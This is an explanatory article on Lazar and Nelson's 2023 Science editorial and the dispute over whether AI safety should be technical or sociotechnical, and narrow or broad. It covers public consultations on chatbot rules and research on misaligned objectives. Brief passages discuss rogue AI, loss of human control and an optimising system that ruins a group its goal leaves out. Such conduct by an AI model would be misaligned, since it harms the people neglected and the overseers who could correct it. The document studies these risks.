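# "AI safety on whose terms?": the 2023 Science editorial by Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson

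## What the editorial said and what prompted it

*AI safety on whose terms?* is a one-page editorial by the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, published in *Science* on 14 July 2023 (volume 381, issue 6654, page 138). It is about AI safety, meaning research and policy that aim to prevent harm from AI systems. People disagree about how many kinds of harm the term should cover. Lazar and Nelson argued that the field focused mostly on how engineers build and test AI models, and that this would leave important questions unanswered. They wanted researchers to study the models together with the society around them. This account is based on the editorial's abstract and on passages that other writers have quoted.

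Lazar is a political philosopher who was at the Australian National University when the editorial appeared. His earlier work was on the ethics of war; he now writes mostly about the power that companies and governments exercise through computing. He founded and directs the MINT Lab, whose members are largely philosophers and computer scientists. The lab moved to Johns Hopkins University in January 2025.

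Nelson works at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. From 2021 to 2023 she served in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which she ran as acting director for much of 2022. The Institute for Advanced Study's profile *Alondra Nelson* describes her as the architect of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles for protecting civil rights and democratic values in the use of automated systems. Her team spent a year consulting people affected by AI, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Overview of the Ethics in AI Annual Lecture with Alondra Nelson*. The Blueprint's first principle is "Safe and Effective Systems", and Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, interprets safety there as covering discrimination and bias. The White House released the Blueprint in October 2022, so Nelson had already worked with a broad idea of safety before the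 editorial.

### Technical and sociotechnical

Technical approaches to AI safety change or test the model itself. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) surveys this work. Developers filter dangerous material out of the text a model learns from, and they adjust the model using people's judgements of which answers are better. In red-teaming, testers pose as malicious users and try to provoke harmful output. Interpretability researchers trace the computations inside a model, since good behaviour in a test may not be enough evidence that it is safe. Others look for ways to supervise models that know more than their supervisors. One proposal is to have a second AI system criticise the first one's answer, so that a person who could not have checked the answer unaided can judge how well it withstands the criticism. Much of this work serves alignment, which means getting an AI system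 to act on the goals or values it is supposed to have.

A sociotechnical approach studies an AI system together with the people, companies, incentives and institutions around it, and looks for remedies in all of them. *Roadmap on Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment and Governance in Sociotechnical Systems* (2024) traces the term to a 1951 study of coal mining by Trist and Bamforth. The approach inherits two ideas from that tradition: machinery and social organisation shape each other, and a system works well only if the two fit. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024) applies this to AI, arguing that a technology's safety in practice depends on its design and also on bureaucracy, labour, social convention and power.

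Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger give a medical example in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*. Pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood, are less accurate on darker skin, and during the Covid pandemic they routinely missed dangerously low levels in some of the hardest-hit groups. One technical fix is to calibrate the device on a wider range of patients, but somebody has to ask whom the device works for before anyone will look for that fix. The technical and sociotechnical approaches therefore overlap, because a sociotechnical diagnosis can lead to an engineering fix.

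Researchers also disagree about what counts as sociotechnical work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini include proposals for auditing AI systems. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a standard accuracy score for classifiers, lists audits that focus on the model among "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals". It instead recommends changes inside organisations: senior posts for safety staff, incentives for habitual sceptics, self-criticism after accidents and near misses, and processes that others can trace. It concedes that even these changes can improve safety but never solve it.

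Present harms come from AI systems already in use, and include discrimination, surveillance, fraud and the exploitation of workers. Extinction risk is the risk that AI kills all humans. Existential risk is broader and also covers a permanent loss of control or of humanity's prospects. People who worry about either risk are often thinking of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that some researchers use "AI safety" and "AGI safety" interchangeably, which by definition leaves present harms at the margin of the field.

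### Spring and summer 2023

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 introduced the general public to large language models, AI systems that learn from huge quantities of text and can write fluent replies. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which has long focused on existential risk, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed it. Researchers who worked on present harms objected that the letter dwelt on speculative dangers and disregarded the damage the industry was already doing.

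In May, more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed a much shorter text, a single sentence about the risk of extinction from AI, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. They called for the world to make reducing this risk "a global priority", and put it in the same class as nuclear war and pandemics. Lazar replied that month in an essay with Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan. The editorial's abstract does not mention the extinction statement. It begins with the rapid adoption of language models, and Lazar and Nelson observe that many people were turning to the field of AI safety for answers. *What is 'AI alignment'?*, published in The Conversation while Britain was convening its safety summit, makes a similar complaint that many in Silicon Valley saw safety through the "speculative lens" of alignment and missed bias, misuse and labour exploitation.

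Lazar and Nelson then write that major AI companies were "purportedly investing heavily" in safety research while cutting their trust and safety teams, the staff who handle abuse and harm, such as fraud or harassment, arising from products in use. They hedge the claim about investment but state the cuts as fact. The abstract includes no company names or sums for either, so the contrast is best read as their own observation about the industry, not a measurement of it.

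Governments were also acting on AI safety. Lazar and Nelson wrote that Britain had just invested £100 million in a Foundation Model Taskforce and was planning an AI safety summit for later that year. Foundation models are large models that developers can adapt to many uses; large language models are the best-known kind. Lazar and Nelson were concerned partly because companies and governments were choosing their research priorities that summer, and a narrow choice could be hard to undo once the money and staff were in place.

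Britain's next steps fit this worry fairly well. On 4 September the government announced that the summit would take place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November and would focus on the grave risks of "frontier AI", the most capable coming systems. Three days later the taskforce, by then called the Frontier AI Taskforce, published a progress report announcing an advisory board drawn from AI research and national security, and a drive to hire technical experts "at start-up speed". Vallor and Luger, who quote these plans, criticised them. A government short of AI engineers has an obvious reason to hire some, but Vallor and Luger's main question was fair. They asked which technical expert has the training to decide whose values and intentions an AI system should follow.

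### What Lazar and Nelson claimed

The editorial contains three claims, and a reader can accept one and reject another.

The editorial's most modest claim is that "the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety is inadequate to address critical questions". Judging by Data & Society's summary of the editorial, these questions were what accountability society needs from the companies that develop AI, and how it should govern a technology that might transform it. A test can establish that a model will explain how to make a poison, but it can't settle who answers for the harm if the company releases the model anyway, or who should have had the power to stop the release. Few people would dispute this, and defenders of the technical agenda could add that their research was never meant to answer such questions. The criticism has more force against governments and companies that treated the technical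 agenda as the whole of AI safety. The word "prevailing" also limits the complaint to the research programme that dominated in 2023 and leaves room for a better one.

The abstract's last sentence goes further: "Only a sociotechnical approach can truly limit current and potential dangers of advanced AI." By including potential dangers, Lazar and Nelson differed from anyone who wanted to drop those and attend to present harms. They claimed that their approach was the right one for both. The reasoning is easy to reconstruct for a future system. If a laboratory finds signs that its newest model is dangerous, what happens next depends on whether managers hear about it, whether a rival is about to release something similar, and whether any regulator can intervene. None of these is a property of the model. The abstract does not specify which potential dangers Lazar and Nelson meant. They may have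 included extinction, or they may have meant something much milder.

The claim also depends on the word "only", which could mean that technical work is not enough or that it is not needed. The wording favours the first, weaker reading, because a sociotechnical approach includes the technical system by definition. A programme that combined model testing with outside oversight and changed incentives would qualify.

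Lazar and Nelson's later activities support the same reading. In her Oxford lecture of October 2023, Nelson called alignment "much too narrow a response" to the challenges of AI. But the Institute for Ethics in AI's write-up also describes the technical encoding of values as challenging and important, though that wording may be the reporter's. In November, Lazar co-organised a workshop at Stanford that brought AI safety researchers together with researchers on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics, according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). He would have had little reason to invite the safety researchers if he thought their work unnecessary. His lab's summary of the editorial, *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, is slightly more ambiguous. It says the editorial argues against a "narrow technical approach" and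 calls "instead" for more sociotechnical work. The word "instead" suggests that sociotechnical work should replace technical work, though "narrow" and "more" do not.

Other researchers have generally read the editorial in the weaker sense. The Australian National University's record of it shows 74 citations. One citing work, *Roadmap on Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment and Governance in Sociotechnical Systems*, credits it with showing that a purely technical view is not enough to ensure safety. Another, *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, cites it in support of a plan to extend existing AI safety work.

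The weaker reading still makes a substantial claim, because saying that technical work alone cannot "truly limit" the danger goes further than saying that it cannot make AI safe. A filter that stops a chatbot from giving instructions for a chemical weapon seems to limit one danger to some degree, whatever institutions surround it. Lazar and Nelson could reply that the company can switch the filter off, that a competitor can do without one, and that the protection lasts only as long as somebody has a reason to keep it. That reply is plausible, but it concerns how durable and widespread the protection is and does not show that the filter achieves nothing.

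The remaining claim is about what safety means. In a passage quoted in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), Lazar and Nelson wrote that years of sociotechnical research had shown that when advanced digital technologies are "left unchecked", companies and others use them to gain power and make money at the expense of human rights, social justice and democracy. They added, "Making advanced AI safe means understanding and mitigating risks to those values, too." Like "potential" in the abstract, the word "too" adds to the list of dangers without removing any.

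This claim is independent of the other two. Someone concerned only with extinction could agree that company incentives are the main problem, and so favour a sociotechnical approach, while denying that social justice has anything to do with AI safety. Someone else could count discrimination as a safety problem but address it with purely technical tools, such as measures of bias in a model's output. The passage's evidence that companies have used technology against people's rights is a reason to protect those rights from AI, but it does not show that this protection should be called AI safety and compete for the same money and staff. That requires a further argument, which Nelson took up in 2024 when she defended the broad definition of AI safety as the original one.

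## The authors' case for a sociotechnical and democratic approach

The editorial is only one page long, so it has little room for argument. Much of the reasoning behind it had appeared about six weeks earlier, on 30 May 2023, in an essay responding to the extinction statement. Lazar wrote that essay with Jeremy Howard of fast.ai and Arvind Narayanan, who researches AI's effects on society. Nelson was not a co-author, so the essay is better evidence of Lazar's thinking than of hers.

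### The May 2023 essay

In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) concede that recent advances may have made it more likely that a future AI system will go rogue and wipe out humanity. But they doubt that reducing this risk is a global priority, a term they reserve for problems that are both urgent and important.

Lazar and Nelson begin their argument with misuse. They expect a "rogue human" with AI's help to cause any given harm much sooner than an AI acting on its own, although the phrase "risk from AI" suggests the latter. They don't explain why, but presumably a much weaker system is enough when a person already has the motive and can fill the gaps in the plan. This empirical forecast is reasonable for something like a cyberattack, but less so for a permanent loss of human control, which is hard to picture without an AI that acts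 on its own.

Lazar and Nelson then claim that, judging by the history of technology, the greatest dangers come from the people who control a technology and use it to gather power and wealth. They point out that the executives who signed the extinction statement were the people best placed to do that. The claim about history is also empirical, and they cite no cases to support it. Someone worried about rogue AI could answer that no earlier technology could pursue its own goals, so the past may be a poor guide.

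Lazar and Nelson are also suspicious of the regulation that industry leaders had proposed. They argue that these rules for future rogue systems would further cement the leaders' own power, and they warn against "Prometheans" who want to profit from bringing people fire and also serve as the firefighters. A licensing scheme could have this effect if OpenAI could easily afford the testing and paperwork and a start-up could not. But a rule can favour the firms that asked for it and still be necessary, so the argument is mainly a reason to scrutinise who drafts the rules.

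In the essay, Lazar and his co-authors also present the signatories with a dilemma. If the signatories think that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to national governments. If they think that runaway AI still needs a scientific advance nobody can foresee, as Lazar and his co-authors suspected, then the harms already under way are more urgent. This argument is effective against anyone who signed the statement and kept building as before. It is weaker as an argument about priorities, because some precautions take years to prepare and such an advance might come soon. It also depends on how distant runaway AI looked in May 2023, so its defenders have to argue the point again as systems improve.

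Weighing present harms against an uncertain later catastrophe is partly a moral question, which evidence about timing can narrow but not settle. Lazar and Nelson try to make the choice less stark by arguing that work on present harms helps with later ones. They ask why anyone would trust us to manage future AI if we won't do the hard work of managing the AI we have. They want institutions that reduce existing risks and can adapt as people learn about new ones, and they accept precautions against dangers that have not yet appeared. Whether work on present harms helps with later ones is an empirical question. A regulator that already had inspectors, legal powers and some practice in standing up to large companies would be useful in an emergency, but not all of its expertise would carry over. An inspector who audits hiring software for discrimination learns little about how to detect a model's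 hidden capabilities.

The last step of the argument is mostly moral. Lazar and his co-authors believe that the future of AI is within our collective control, perhaps more so than pandemics, nuclear war or climate change. They therefore think that before anyone invites comments on the rules for "god-like AI", somebody should ask "whether there is, anywhere, a democratic majority for creating such systems at all". Safety research could inform the answer but couldn't settle it, because people might reasonably refuse even a safe system that they did not want to live under. However, a majority might well vote for god-like AI, and it is unclear why a majority in one country should decide for everyone else.

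### A theorem about neglected interests

Lazar pursued both the sociotechnical and the democratic sides of this argument at the Stanford workshop on 16 and 17 November 2023. According to Stanford HAI's report, he opened the workshop by calling for deep technical work and an equally robust understanding of how technology interacts with incentives and power. Shazeda Ahmed of UCLA then described AI safety researchers as a close-knit community with its own forums, forecasting sites and prize competitions. César Valenzuela and Jacqueline Harding, who wrote the report, add that such a uniform community risks excluding outsiders.

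Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a technical AI safety researcher at MIT, reached a similar conclusion. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several features of the world and a machine whose goal lists only some of them. Resources are limited, so the machine cannot improve every feature at once, and it raises its score whenever it moves resources from an unlisted feature to a listed one.

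Their example is a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but put only the first two into the system's goal. The total value rises at first, then levels off and drops. In the simulation, it eventually turns negative whichever two features the designers choose.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, pursuing any fixed and incomplete goal eventually leaves the person worse off by as much as one cares to name. One sufficient set of conditions is that:

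- the values of the features simply add up, and so do their costs;
- each further unit of resources spent on a feature brings less value than the last, shrinking towards nothing;
- raising a feature always uses up at least some minimum of resources;
- at least one unlisted feature can fall very far before it reaches its lowest possible level.

At the workshop, Hadfield-Menell kept the mathematics the same but had each feature represent what a different person or group cares about. If the system's goal leaves out what one group cares about, that group will be worse off, not just miss the benefits, because the system will end up taking from it to serve the others.

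This calculation, which is not from the paper, illustrates the effect. Three groups share 12 units of a resource. Each gains the natural logarithm of its share, so every extra unit is worth less than the one before. The first two groups always split equally whatever the third does not get.

| What the system does | Third group's share | First two groups' total | Third group's value | Overall total |
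|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serves all three equally | 4 | 2.77 | 1.39 | 4.16 |
| Serves only the first two | 0.01 | 3.58 | −4.61 | −1.02 |
| Serves only the first two, and presses on | 0.0001 | 3.58 | −9.21 | −5.63 |
| Serves only the first two, but must leave the third 3 units | 3 | 3.01 | 1.10 | 4.11 |

Serving only two groups raises their combined total from 2.77 to 3.58 but cuts the overall total from 4.16 to −1.02. If the third group's share then drops from 0.01 to 0.0001, the two favoured groups gain less than 0.002 while the third loses 4.6. The overall total falls without limit as the third share nears zero. With a guaranteed minimum of 3 units, however, neglecting the third group barely lowers the total. The strength of the theorem's conclusion therefore depends largely on how far the neglected group can fall.

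It also depends on the groups' interests being independent, as members of the workshop audience pointed out. In the example, the system can ruin the third group without harming the other two. If those two traded with the third group or lived alongside it, its ruin would hurt them as well, and the system would have a reason to stop. Real interests are often connected in this way, though probably less so for the poorest and most isolated groups.

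The result supports counting everyone's interests, but it doesn't show that everyone must have a vote. A designer who knew what all three groups wanted could write it into the goal without consulting anybody, and a legal right could supply the guaranteed minimum. The case for participation depends on the further premise that designers often don't know what they have left out and that the people harmed tend to notice first. That seems true often enough to matter, but it supports listening to people more strongly than letting them decide.

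Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to stop the machine from affecting anything its goal does not mention. The other is to let a person update the goal regularly, provided the machine changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. The second fits a sociotechnical approach fairly well, because safety then depends on someone outside the system who can see what it is doing and correct it. But their model has only one such person and cannot be used to decide who that should be. Their theorem can also support more technical conclusions. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites it among works that discuss limiting how hard a system optimises.

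### Two early attempts at public input

Two other teams at the workshop had tried to find out what people outside the companies wanted from a chatbot. For *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024), all at Google DeepMind, held eight focus groups by video with 44 Americans between December 2022 and March 2023. They recruited separate groups of women, Latina and Latino people, African Americans and Southeast Asians because these groups have historically been marginalised.

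Participants rated invented conversations with a chatbot and discussed their reasons. In one, the chatbot tells a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia that they no longer count as underprivileged after five years in industry and cannot get a scholarship. A participant objected that the chatbot had jumped to a conclusion and might put someone off higher education. Two of the researchers turned comments like this into 38 rules, and outside experts checked them against what participants had said.

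The participants' rules differed noticeably from those that companies had written for Anthropic's Claude, Google DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. Impartiality accounted for 21% of the participants' rules, 4% of Sparrow's and none of Claude's or Llama 2's. Rules against harmful output made up 11% of the participants' set and between 30% and 73% of the companies' sets. The participants' rules included nothing on human rights or existential risk, but the researchers had built the conversations around toxic speech, so this is weak evidence of what participants cared about. Bergman and colleagues did not train a model on the rules, and they leave open whether such rules would reduce harm better than a company's own.

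In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a model using Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of teaching a model to follow a written list of principles, or constitution. A model compares possible answers against the principles, and training favours the answers that follow them more closely. Anthropic's staff had written the constitution for Claude. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, which runs public consultations on AI, asked 1,002 American adults to propose principles and vote on one another's. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and geography, but excluded people who had not come across generative AI. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

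Software sorted the voters into two groups by opinion. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the proportion of one group likely to agree by the proportion of the other, and they kept statements that scored above roughly 0.72. A hypothetical statement with 95% support in one group and 50% in the other would score 0.475 and fail, although it would pass an ordinary majority vote. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The formula partly addresses this objection, but it protects only minorities big enough for the software to identify, and the software found just two groups.

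Relying on consensus also meant that the public constitution gave no guidance on some of the questions that divided the participants most. Huang and colleagues dropped a statement that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare, because the two groups disagreed about both. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between accepted principles.

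They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, which shared about half their ideas. The public's constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The public's model scored 72.3% on a broad test of knowledge and language and 85.6% on school mathematics, compared with 72.4% and 85.2% for the other model. Human raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless the two were. The public's model showed less stereotyping on all nine social dimensions tested. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's blog post on the same experiment, the team calls this difference "clear but small". None of the tests measured whether either model followed its constitution, so it is hard to say how far the public got what it had asked for.

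### Who runs the consultation

Companies organised or co-organised both projects, and audience members at the workshop asked whether a study by a leading AI developer could make its rules legitimate. They also noted that researchers, not community members, had written the STELA rules. The speakers acknowledged the concern about private companies leading democratic projects.

Anthropic's experiment illustrates the problem. One participant proposed restricting AI access for people with a criminal record. The organisers removed the statement under criteria that excluded proposals they found irrelevant, technically infeasible or too concerned with what the product could do. Whatever its merits, the proposal was about who may use AI, which is the kind of question a sociotechnical approach would put to the public. The organisers accepted only instructions about how a chatbot should answer. Huang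 and colleagues warned that their method did not cover organisational or governance decisions and could distract from them.

Critics also questioned when the public is consulted and who is included. Companies usually apply rules like these during fine-tuning, which adjusts a language model's behaviour after its main training. *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, from Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, reports the concern that this is too late to remove biases the model has already picked up. Marie-Therese Png of Oxford argued that consulting people in only one country was inadequate, because the industry relies on cheap labour in poorer countries whose people have little say in how AI systems are assessed.

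A different exercise in June 2023 came closer to asking about priorities. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization*, 1,000 Americans ranked and submitted statements about what they wanted to ensure in "making AI safe for the public". OpenAI agreed to consider and respond to the results, but did not commit to following them.

OpenAI has since gone further, but it has kept the final decision for itself. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible answers to sensitive questions. It then compared their rankings with those of an AI model applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. That figure may be slightly inflated, because the model had already learned from data on human preferences, which OpenAI concedes probably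 influenced how it read the rules. The larger disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

OpenAI's staff turned the disagreements into proposed changes. After an internal review, the company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not check the final proposals with participants, and it admits that a process with so many automated parts may not offer enough legitimacy. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* nevertheless presents this kind of feedback as a way "to help keep humanity in control" of how people use and shape AI.

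Anthropic published a new 79-page constitution for Claude in January 2026. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the legal scholar Abiri (2026) complains that it neither mentions the 2023 experiment nor uses its lessons. Abiri grants that the document is thoughtful and open about the company's intentions, but argues that openness does not give a company democratic authority over the people its system affects. Abiri also describes the 50% overlap between the two earlier constitutions as 50% divergence. This makes the public sound more opposed to Anthropic than it was, since Huang and colleagues describe mostly differences of emphasis. But the objection about authority would apply even if the public had written exactly the same rules.

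Anthropic (2026) has also published a much larger study of public opinion, a survey of 51,993 Americans that YouGov carried out in November and December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, while 71% wanted government involved in its development and regulation. These answers support Lazar's suspicion of leaving the decisions to industry. They give less support to simply handing those decisions to elected governments, because only 20% trusted the federal government with them, while 43% trusted independent experts. When respondents picked three measures to ensure that AI serves humanity, 27% included slowing its development for safety. This doesn't answer the essay's question about a democratic majority, since people who left slowing down out of their top three may still have favoured it. The survey also gave respondents no power over what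 Anthropic builds, whereas Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, want a citizens' assembly independent of both the companies and national governments.

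## The dispute over how much "AI safety" should cover

People on both sides of the field read the editorial. Data & Society, a research institute in New York, put it first on a July 2024 reading list about why AI safety needs a sociotechnical approach. Some researchers who fear losing control of advanced AI have also cited it, even though Lazar and Nelson were criticising the kind of research that many of them do.

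One such work, the *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, makes 15 research proposals, ranging from interpreting models to designing liability law and supporting whistleblowers. Samuel Curtis and 13 co-authors developed it mostly from conversations at a 2023 workshop in Berkeley. They left out suggestions that involved no new research, such as creating public institutions or changing corporate structures. That limit is sensible for a research agenda, but it excludes some of the most obvious sociotechnical remedies.

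*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the editorial a smaller role. They want AI systems to come with a mathematical guarantee built from three parts: a formal model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification or limits the probability that the system violates it. They accept that safety is also a societal problem, because a technical solution is not enough if the world does not adopt it. For the political side they refer readers to Lazar and Nelson, among others, and they concentrate on the engineering.

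On this view, society has a role mainly after the engineers have finished. Lazar and Nelson's questions arise earlier, when somebody has to decide which effects are acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues partly recognise this, since they state in their definition that collective deliberation should ideally set the criteria for risk.

David Krueger, another author of the research agenda, made a fuller case from the extinction side in a talk three weeks after the Stanford workshop. *Sociotechnical AI safety* (Krueger, 2023) does not mention the editorial. Krueger argued that safety is expensive and benefits everyone, so no company has enough reason to pay for it. Better alignment could even make matters worse for a while, because nobody wants to deploy a system that works badly, but a useful system that is still untrustworthy is very tempting to sell. He added that AI ethics researchers had relevant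 expertise and that, as far as he could tell, nobody in his own community really understood theirs. Someone who cares only about extinction can therefore have good reasons to study incentives and institutions.

Few people seem to have moved into this work. Shallow Review's *Aligned to who?*, part of a survey of technical safety research, lists Lazar and the Curtis agenda under the question of whose values AI should follow. It estimates that the equivalent of 5 to 15 full-time people work on that question.

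### The case for a narrow meaning

In March 2024 Albergotti reported on a growing argument over what "AI safety" should include. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction from AI for more than a decade, said that stopping AI from killing everyone and making banks' AI lend fairly were different problems and needed different names. He thought most researchers on bias were scornful of extinction risk, and guessed that bias researchers were broadening the term "in an effort to kill anti-extinction efforts".

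The first point is reasonable, though two problems can have their own names and still belong to one field. The second is a guess about motives, and he gave no evidence for it in the article. People on the other side have a similar suspicion, that extinction warnings serve the companies that issue them. Neither suspicion helps much in deciding what "AI safety" should cover.

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, asked for precision. He said people worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes, and he guessed that the use of "safety" might be near its peak. His advice also applies to people worried about extinction, so it is a weaker argument for reserving the term for them than for using it less often.

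Others worried that AI safety would come to be seen as a partisan issue. Google's Gemini had recently produced pictures of America's founding fathers as Black, and conservatives were complaining about "woke AI". Someone who attended a federal advisory committee's discussion of the term "AI safety" told Albergotti about a concern that it now covered both contested matters, such as content moderation, and uncontested ones, such as bioweapons. If the public came to see all of it as partisan, work on bioweapons could suffer too.

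Albergotti shared this concern and compared AI safety to workplace safety. America's workplace safety agency would struggle, he wrote, if it also had to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions. This is a good reason to divide the work among several agencies but a weaker reason to narrow the meaning of "AI safety", because a broad field can still have specialists. Medicine, for example, includes both surgeons and epidemiologists.

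Nelson replied that the narrow meaning was the new one. She said that academic researchers, and then trust and safety teams, had first worked out what safe algorithmic systems required, and had always defined safety broadly. In her account, Britain's AI Safety Institute had tried to narrow this work to technical issues with future advanced systems. The United States had kept the broad meaning, which in Vice President Kamala Harris's speech that weekend included young people's mental health, fraud against older people and the surveillance of workers.

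Her history is more convincing about the work than about the phrase "AI safety". Albergotti wrote that for most of the previous decade a small group had used the phrase for largely theoretical catastrophic risks, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini think this meaning is as old as the phrase. But they also quote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential technical paper from 2016, whose definition covers unintended and harmful behaviour from badly designed systems and does not specify how severe the harm must be. Both meanings therefore have precedent, and neither side can settle the dispute by appealing to history.

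### Harm, power and legitimacy

Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which meaning of "AI safety" would be most useful, and set aside the historical question. They propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. In their view, any definition should explain what the field's typical projects have in common, and using it should help to reduce harm.

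Their definition does well on the first test because the same research often applies to mild and catastrophic harms. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained them. A definition limited to future catastrophes would divide this shared research.

For the second test, they imagine three research communities. The first chooses projects by how much harm they are expected to prevent, the second considers only catastrophes from future systems, and the third considers only projects that use engineering methods. They expect the first to prevent the most harm because it rules out no projects in advance. It would still prioritize work on preventing extinction if that work were expected to prevent the most harm, although they suspect it would not be. They also want AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

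The comparison is slightly too simple because it assumes that the broad community would judge projects on their merits. Funders follow fashion and political pressure, and a separate field can protect work that they would otherwise neglect. People also disagree about the merits. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% will want to spend heavily on reducing it however "AI safety" is defined, while someone who puts it at one in a million will not. A broad definition would bring these people to the same conferences, which may be worthwhile, but they would still disagree about how to divide the money.

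Harding and Kirk-Giannini then concede that their definition leaves out some questions, which matters a good deal for the editorial. They list these questions to show that the definition is not trivially broad. Citing earlier work by Lazar, they write that questions about power and legitimacy "are not naturally posed in the language of harm reduction". They also say that proposals for accountability aim primarily at justice for people AI has harmed.

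Suppose a company's AI system allocates a city's public housing more accurately and fairly than officials did. Nobody is worse off, so a safety researcher looking for harm to reduce would find nothing to fix, but residents could still ask what right the company has to decide.

If Harding and Kirk-Giannini are right, even a very broad definition of AI safety leaves out some of the questions about accountability and governance that concerned Lazar and Nelson. Their own definition does cover harm from the concentration of private power, such as a company using AI to crush its rivals, but it might not cover a company that governed people well without their consent.

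One possible reply is that losing a say in how one is governed is itself a harm. The editorial suggests this when it refers to "risks to those values", which include democracy. But if every wrong counts as a harm, almost any objection to AI becomes a safety objection, and the term "safety" becomes much less useful. It is probably better to concede that some wrongs are not safety problems and argue that governing AI well takes more than making it safe. The editorial's criticism of the technical agenda would still stand, but "safety" would cover less than the editorial claims.

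In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, written two weeks after Harris's speech, Brian Chen (2023) of Data & Society warned critics of the industry against the term even in its broad sense. He drew on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of civil rights. The Truman administration tried to protect Black Americans from white mobs by promising freedom from "lawless violence". Murakawa argues that this made lawful violence look legitimate, and that reformers modernised the police instead of questioning what they did.

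Chen expects something similar with AI. Once the official aim is to use a technology safely, campaigners can demand audits and risk assessments but find it harder to ask whether companies should be collecting the data or weakening workers' bargaining power at all. This is plausible, but a single case from policing cannot show that it will happen with AI. Safety regulation also sometimes blocks a product altogether, as when a regulator refuses to approve a drug. Chen's warning applies best to a safety policy that consists only of tests and paperwork.

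### What safety researchers work on

Critics say that AI safety research is fixated on extinction and that it is too technical. Only the second criticism appears in the editorial's abstract. Several teams have since counted papers, which allows a rough check of both criticisms.

For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh searched two large databases of mainly peer-reviewed research on 1 November 2023 and added influential papers by following citations. They kept 383 of nearly 2,800 candidates. The most common concern was noisy or unusual data, which can make a system misclassify its inputs. The least common of their eight categories was undesirable behaviour, which included the theoretical papers on superintelligence. They concluded that the field was much broader than its association with existential risk suggests.

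This is decent evidence against the charge of fixation, with two qualifications. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out online forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where people worried about extinction do much of their thinking, and they included few preprints. They also searched for the word "robust", which brings in much ordinary engineering, although they kept only papers that gave a need for safe AI as a motive. Their results do nothing to rebut the charge of a technical focus, since the largest group of papers developed and tested algorithms.

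A much larger count supports that charge more directly. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. The share of papers on safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4%, overtaking the share on ethics. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 94% relied on automated metrics. Only 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and eight safety papers mentioned race.

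The gap between 11% and 78% comes partly from the definitions. Silva and Oduro put each paper in a single category, and they defined safety by risks such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control, and ethics by harms such as discrimination. A safety paper about racial discrimination would therefore usually have counted as ethics. They chose the narrow definition of safety because they wanted to examine the meaning institutions had adopted. The figure for automated metrics is more informative, because a paper could study the people who use models and still meet that definition.

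*Brainrot* (2026) puts safety's share of papers at leading AI conferences in 2025 at about 12%, nearly double Silva and Oduro's figure, which illustrates how much such estimates depend on the categories used. Its categories include addiction and the loss of skills through relying on AI, but only 10 of about 18,000 papers that year dealt with threats of this kind. Including present harms in a definition of safety evidently does not ensure that researchers study them.

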